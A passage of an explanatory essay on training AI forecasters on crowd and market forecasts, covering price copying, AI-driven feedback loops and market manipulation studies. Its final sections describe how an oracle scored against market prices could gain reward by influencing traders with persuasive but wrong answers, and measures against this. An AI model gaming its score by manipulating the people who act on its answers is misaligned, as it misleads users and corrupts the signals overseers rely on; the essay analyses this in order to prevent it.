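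Whether the claim is true is then a separate, unobserved variable to which the model must assign a probability. Whenever somebody says X, the model must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. A single fact can explain what many people say, so Bengio and colleagues expect facts to account for the data more compactly than a separate explanation for each speaker would.

Applied to forecasting, the training data would record that a panel gave an event a 30% chance on a certain date. The model would treat this as evidence about the event, using Bayes' rule:

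new odds = old odds × (how often the panel says 30% before events that happen / how often it says 30% before events that don't).

Suppose 40% of similar events happen, so the odds before seeing the panel's forecast are 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The panel forecasts 30% for 10% of the events that happen and for 30% of those that don't. After a 30% forecast, the odds are 0.67 × (0.1/0.3) = 0.22, a probability of about 18%. The model would predict 18% if asked about the event and 30% if asked about the panel's forecast.

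The two frequencies in this example have to come from resolved questions. Without outcomes, the model must judge the panel's reliability from how well its statements fit with other statements and with measurements, which can help but may not be enough. For example, a model could treat the AI researchers' dates for tasks and occupations as statements and look for one underlying date and an effect of wording that together explain both answers. But an underlying date of 2047, with the "occupations" wording adding 69 years, fits as well as a date of 2116 with the "tasks" wording subtracting 69 years, and so does any date in between.

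The proposal is also largely untested. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for sorting claims from facts, not a finished algorithm. They say their assumption that facts will win out still needs to be validated. They also acknowledge that the method only partly solves the human simulator problem, because a model may hold information that it can't express in words.

### Saying whose forecast it is

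Developers can apply an easier remedy today by changing what the answer claims. The model would output "A panel of 40 superforecasters, answering this question today, would give a median of about 12%" instead of "The probability is 12%." *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which also argues for Scientist AI, gives a similar example of honest wording: "This person believes that AI will never surpass humans".

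The developer can check such an answer within days by asking a panel, even if the question is about 2040 or depends on a condition that never comes true. The label should specify who is on the panel, what wording they see and whether they may use AI, since each could change the panel's median forecast.

However, users usually want to know about the event. Suppose someone can pay $15 for insurance that pays $100 if the event happens. If they care only about the expected payout, they should buy it when the probability is above 15%, so a panel median of 12% suggests that they shouldn't. But if 20% of the events that such panels put at 12% happen, they should. The user has to make that correction without help from the model, and has no track record to use for events in 2040.

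The user also loses any information the model has that the panel doesn't, such as the contents of a document the panel hasn't read. The more a model surpasses human forecasters, the more useful information this kind of answer leaves out. A developer could offer a second number, produced by training on outcomes, as the model's own estimate. A large gap between the two numbers would at least alert the user that the model's estimate differs from the panel's.

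### Looking the answer up

If the crowd's forecast is already public, a model can match it without understanding the event or the crowd. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that ForecastBench scores unresolved market questions against the crowd's latest forecast, so a system can match that forecast by finding the relevant market and copying its number.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that several models came close to copying the market price when their prompts included it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. This put GPT-4.5 ahead of several newer models on market questions. Copying also made progress look slower. The best scores on these questions improved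 by 0.015 a year on the leaderboard that allows prices, but by 0.036 a year on the one that withholds them.

More elaborate systems may also rely on market prices. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions about as accurately as the market. According to the system's explanation of its forecast for the April 2026 meeting, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

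A model that can look up its labels during training can be useful, but it may learn very little that helps with a question that has no market.

To prevent this, the developer has to remove prices from the prompt and search results and block forecasting sites from the model's search tool. The model's original training text can contain forecasts too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* mentions a Manifold question about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. The safest test uses new questions and a panel whose forecasts stay private until the model has answered.

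### Why a close match doesn't prove copying

Any two accurate forecasters will agree closely when some events are very likely and others very unlikely. Suppose the true probabilities in a test have a standard deviation of 35 points, and the market and the model each add an independent error with a standard deviation of s. The correlation between their forecasts is

0.35² / (0.35² + s²).

With errors of 8 points, the correlation is 0.95. To reach 0.994, both would need errors of less than 3 points, so independent skill probably doesn't explain GPT-4.5's result. It could more plausibly explain weaker matches. Dominus found correlations above 0.95 in 77 of 531 sets of ForecastBench forecasts, but above 0.99 in only nine. About half of the benchmark's market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100, where agreement is easy.

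Shared sources can raise the correlation further. If the model and the traders read the same misleading poll, they may make the same mistake without seeing each other's forecasts. Dominus also notes that outside teams don't publish their prompts, so a forecast close to the current price could come from an older price in the prompt or from a live search.

A developer with access to the model can measure how much it relies on the market price by showing it an altered price on randomly chosen questions and blocking access to the real one. Suppose the model forecasts 33% when the prompt gives a price of 30%, and 49% when it gives 50%. The 20-point change in the price moved the forecast by 16 points, so the model puts a weight of about 80% on the price. The weight would be 100% if the model simply copied the price and zero if it ignored it. A high weight isn't necessarily a fault, because the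 price may be the best evidence available, but the model may be less accurate on questions that have no price.

### AI forecasts inside the labels

People and trading programs use AI forecasts, so the crowd forecasts used for training may already reflect the output of earlier models.

In September 2026 the investing app Public announced that customers' AI agents could trade event contracts through Kalshi (Grigera Naón, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, 2026). The agents can also use prediction-market data to guide other investments. Astral Codex Ten repeats a start-up founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and says that people with similar AIs are now competing for the same profits.

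The best figures on automated trading come from *Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026), which classified the accounts trading Polymarket's short cryptocurrency contracts between 15 February and 15 March 2026.

| Length of contract | Share of volume from automated accounts |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 55% |
| 15 minutes | 62% |
| 1 hour | 45% |
| 4 hours to a week | 31% |

Armani identified automated accounts by how often, on how many days and at what hours they traded. The figures therefore include simple programs that react to the price of Bitcoin and don't show how much of the trading used AI forecasts. They also cover contracts that don't need proxy labels. The automated share was lowest for the longest contracts, but the data don't extend to political markets that last for months or years.

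A small share of trading can have a large effect on the price. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) cites a study of real markets in which informed traders were a small minority, yet markets that included them produced better forecasts.

Human panels also use AI. De Neufville says top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. Good Judgment uses it for tasks from generating questions to writing reports, although people remain involved in all its client work.

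### What happens to independence

Suppose 40 people make independent forecasts, each with a typical error of 20 points. The error of their average is about 3.2 points. If each person instead gives equal weight to their own view and to the same AI forecast, which has an independent error of 10 points, individual errors fall to about 11 points. But the error of the average rises to 5.2 points, because the AI's error is the same for everyone. Estimize users who looked at one another's forecasts showed the same pattern of better individual forecasts and a worse average.

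If forecasters consult the model that the developer is training, the label already contains half of the model's error, so even perfect training on that label would remove only the other half.

AI traders can also make the same mistakes as one another. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes simulated markets in which ten agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, traded on 50 questions. The results were concentrated at two extremes, with all ten agents right or all ten wrong. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on about one question in 300. This is an extreme case because all ten agents ran on one model, and seeing the market price before trading may have added to their agreement.

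This makes it harder to interpret agreement between forecasts. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasting systems whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. One estimated the probability at 7% and the other at 8.8%, while a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. This agreement would be reassuring if the three forecasts were independent, but such systems usually run on general models like ChatGPT or Claude, so the two AI forecasts could share a mistake. A human who consulted AI could share it too.

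### How the loop builds up errors

The loop begins when a developer trains a model on human forecasts and the model adds a small error of its own, a, in the same direction each time. People and trading agents then use the model, so that it accounts for a share w of the next crowd forecast. The developer trains a new model on that forecast. The new model inherits part of the old error and adds its own:

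new error = w × old error + a.

Here, error means the distance from what people would have forecast without AI. After enough rounds of training, it settles at a/(1 − w). The table shows the result if each round adds two points.

| Model's share of the crowd forecast | Error after many rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 points |
| 50% | 4 points |
| 80% | 10 points |
| 90% | 20 points |

The loop also slows the response to new evidence from people. With a share of 80%, a 10-point rise in people's own views raises the next model's forecast by only two points.

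The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every new model errs in the same direction and that nobody notices. Traders who rely on a bad model lose money on questions that resolve quickly, which should reduce the model's share, but on questions about 2040 they may not find out for years that the model is bad.

A developer can limit the problem by paying a panel to forecast without AI, or by recording each person's answer before they consult AI. Forecasts made before people had useful AI also avoid the problem, but they don't cover new questions. For other labels, the developer should at least record who made the forecast, when, and with what help. Market prices are harder to correct because nobody can separate the human and AI contributions.

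### How long a false price lasts

Somebody can also move a price deliberately. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) found in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that the effects can last for months, although many economists have argued that other traders quickly undo such attempts. They used 817 Manifold markets, each with at least ten traders. They bought Yes in a randomly chosen third until the price rose by five points, bought No in another third until it fell by five points, and left the rest alone.

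| Time after the trade | Gap between Yes and No groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

A label taken two months after a five-point push would therefore still be wrong by almost three points on average. Each trade was also cheap, costing at most 200 units of Manifold's own currency, which users could convert at the time into a $2 donation to charity.

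Rasooly and Rozzi explain the result with a model in which traders partly learn from the price itself, so a false price changes what they believe. In line with this, prices recovered faster when traders had another forecast to look at. On questions that also appeared on Metaculus, 47% of the effect disappeared within a week, compared with 23% on the others, although a difference of this size could be chance. Markets with more traders also recovered faster. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, 37% of the effect disappeared within a week.

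A follow-up used 110 Manifold markets in a currency traders could redeem for dollars. The researchers moved each price by four points, at an average cost of about $16. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, but the gap remained six days later.

Neither experiment covered the prices developers most need. The researchers excluded long-running markets because they considered them unrepresentative, but noted that a market resolving in, say, 2030 may be relatively easy to manipulate. They also had no evidence from very large markets, where moving the price costs far more.

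Outcome labels can have a related problem when traders can influence the result. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines this in Polymarket's short-term cryptocurrency contracts. The signs of manipulation are concentrated in Bitcoin, by far the most heavily traded of the six coins studied, so high trading volume doesn't guarantee that a label is free of manipulation.

### When an oracle could gain by moving the price

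A system that is rewarded for matching a market price can improve its score by predicting the price or by changing it. Suppose it forecasts 60% and the price would otherwise be 40 cents, which gives a squared error of 0.04. If it has a trading account, it can buy Yes shares until the price reaches 60 cents and the error falls to zero.

An oracle can't trade, but people and trading agents can act on its answers. If they move the price halfway to the oracle's forecast, the price becomes 50 cents and the squared error falls to 0.01. If they move it a fraction k of the way, the error is multiplied by (1 − k)². A more persuasive explanation increases k, so persuasive answers get a higher reward even when they are wrong. An oracle scored on outcomes has this incentive only if its answer can affect the event, as a public forecast of a bank run might.

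An oracle can gain from moving the price only if traders act on its answer before the developer records the price used as the label, and only if the resulting score affects the oracle's training or the developer's choice between versions. Training on prices recorded before the answer avoids this problem, because the answer can't change them. Labels taken from later forecasts are riskier. If the oracle publishes a forecast in January and the label is the June price, traders have five months to respond.

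Bengio and colleagues would remove the direct reward for moving prices by training only on a fixed dataset. Their rules also forbid choosing between versions of a model by how their predictions turned out after release. Events after release can enter the training data for a later model, but only as a record of what happened. That data could still contain prices that an earlier model had influenced.

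Armstrong and O'Rourke's scheme of hiding some answers and rewarding the oracle only for those would also work here. With a price as the label, the developer could reveal the answer after a week instead of waiting until 2040. Until then, the answer has to stay hidden from trading agents as well as people. Published answers to related questions could still move the price.

Hiding answers at random also lets the developer measure the oracle's influence on prices. Suppose June prices are on average eight points from the January forecasts that stayed hidden, but only five points from those the developer published. With enough questions to rule out chance, the difference would show that publication moved prices towards the oracle's answers.
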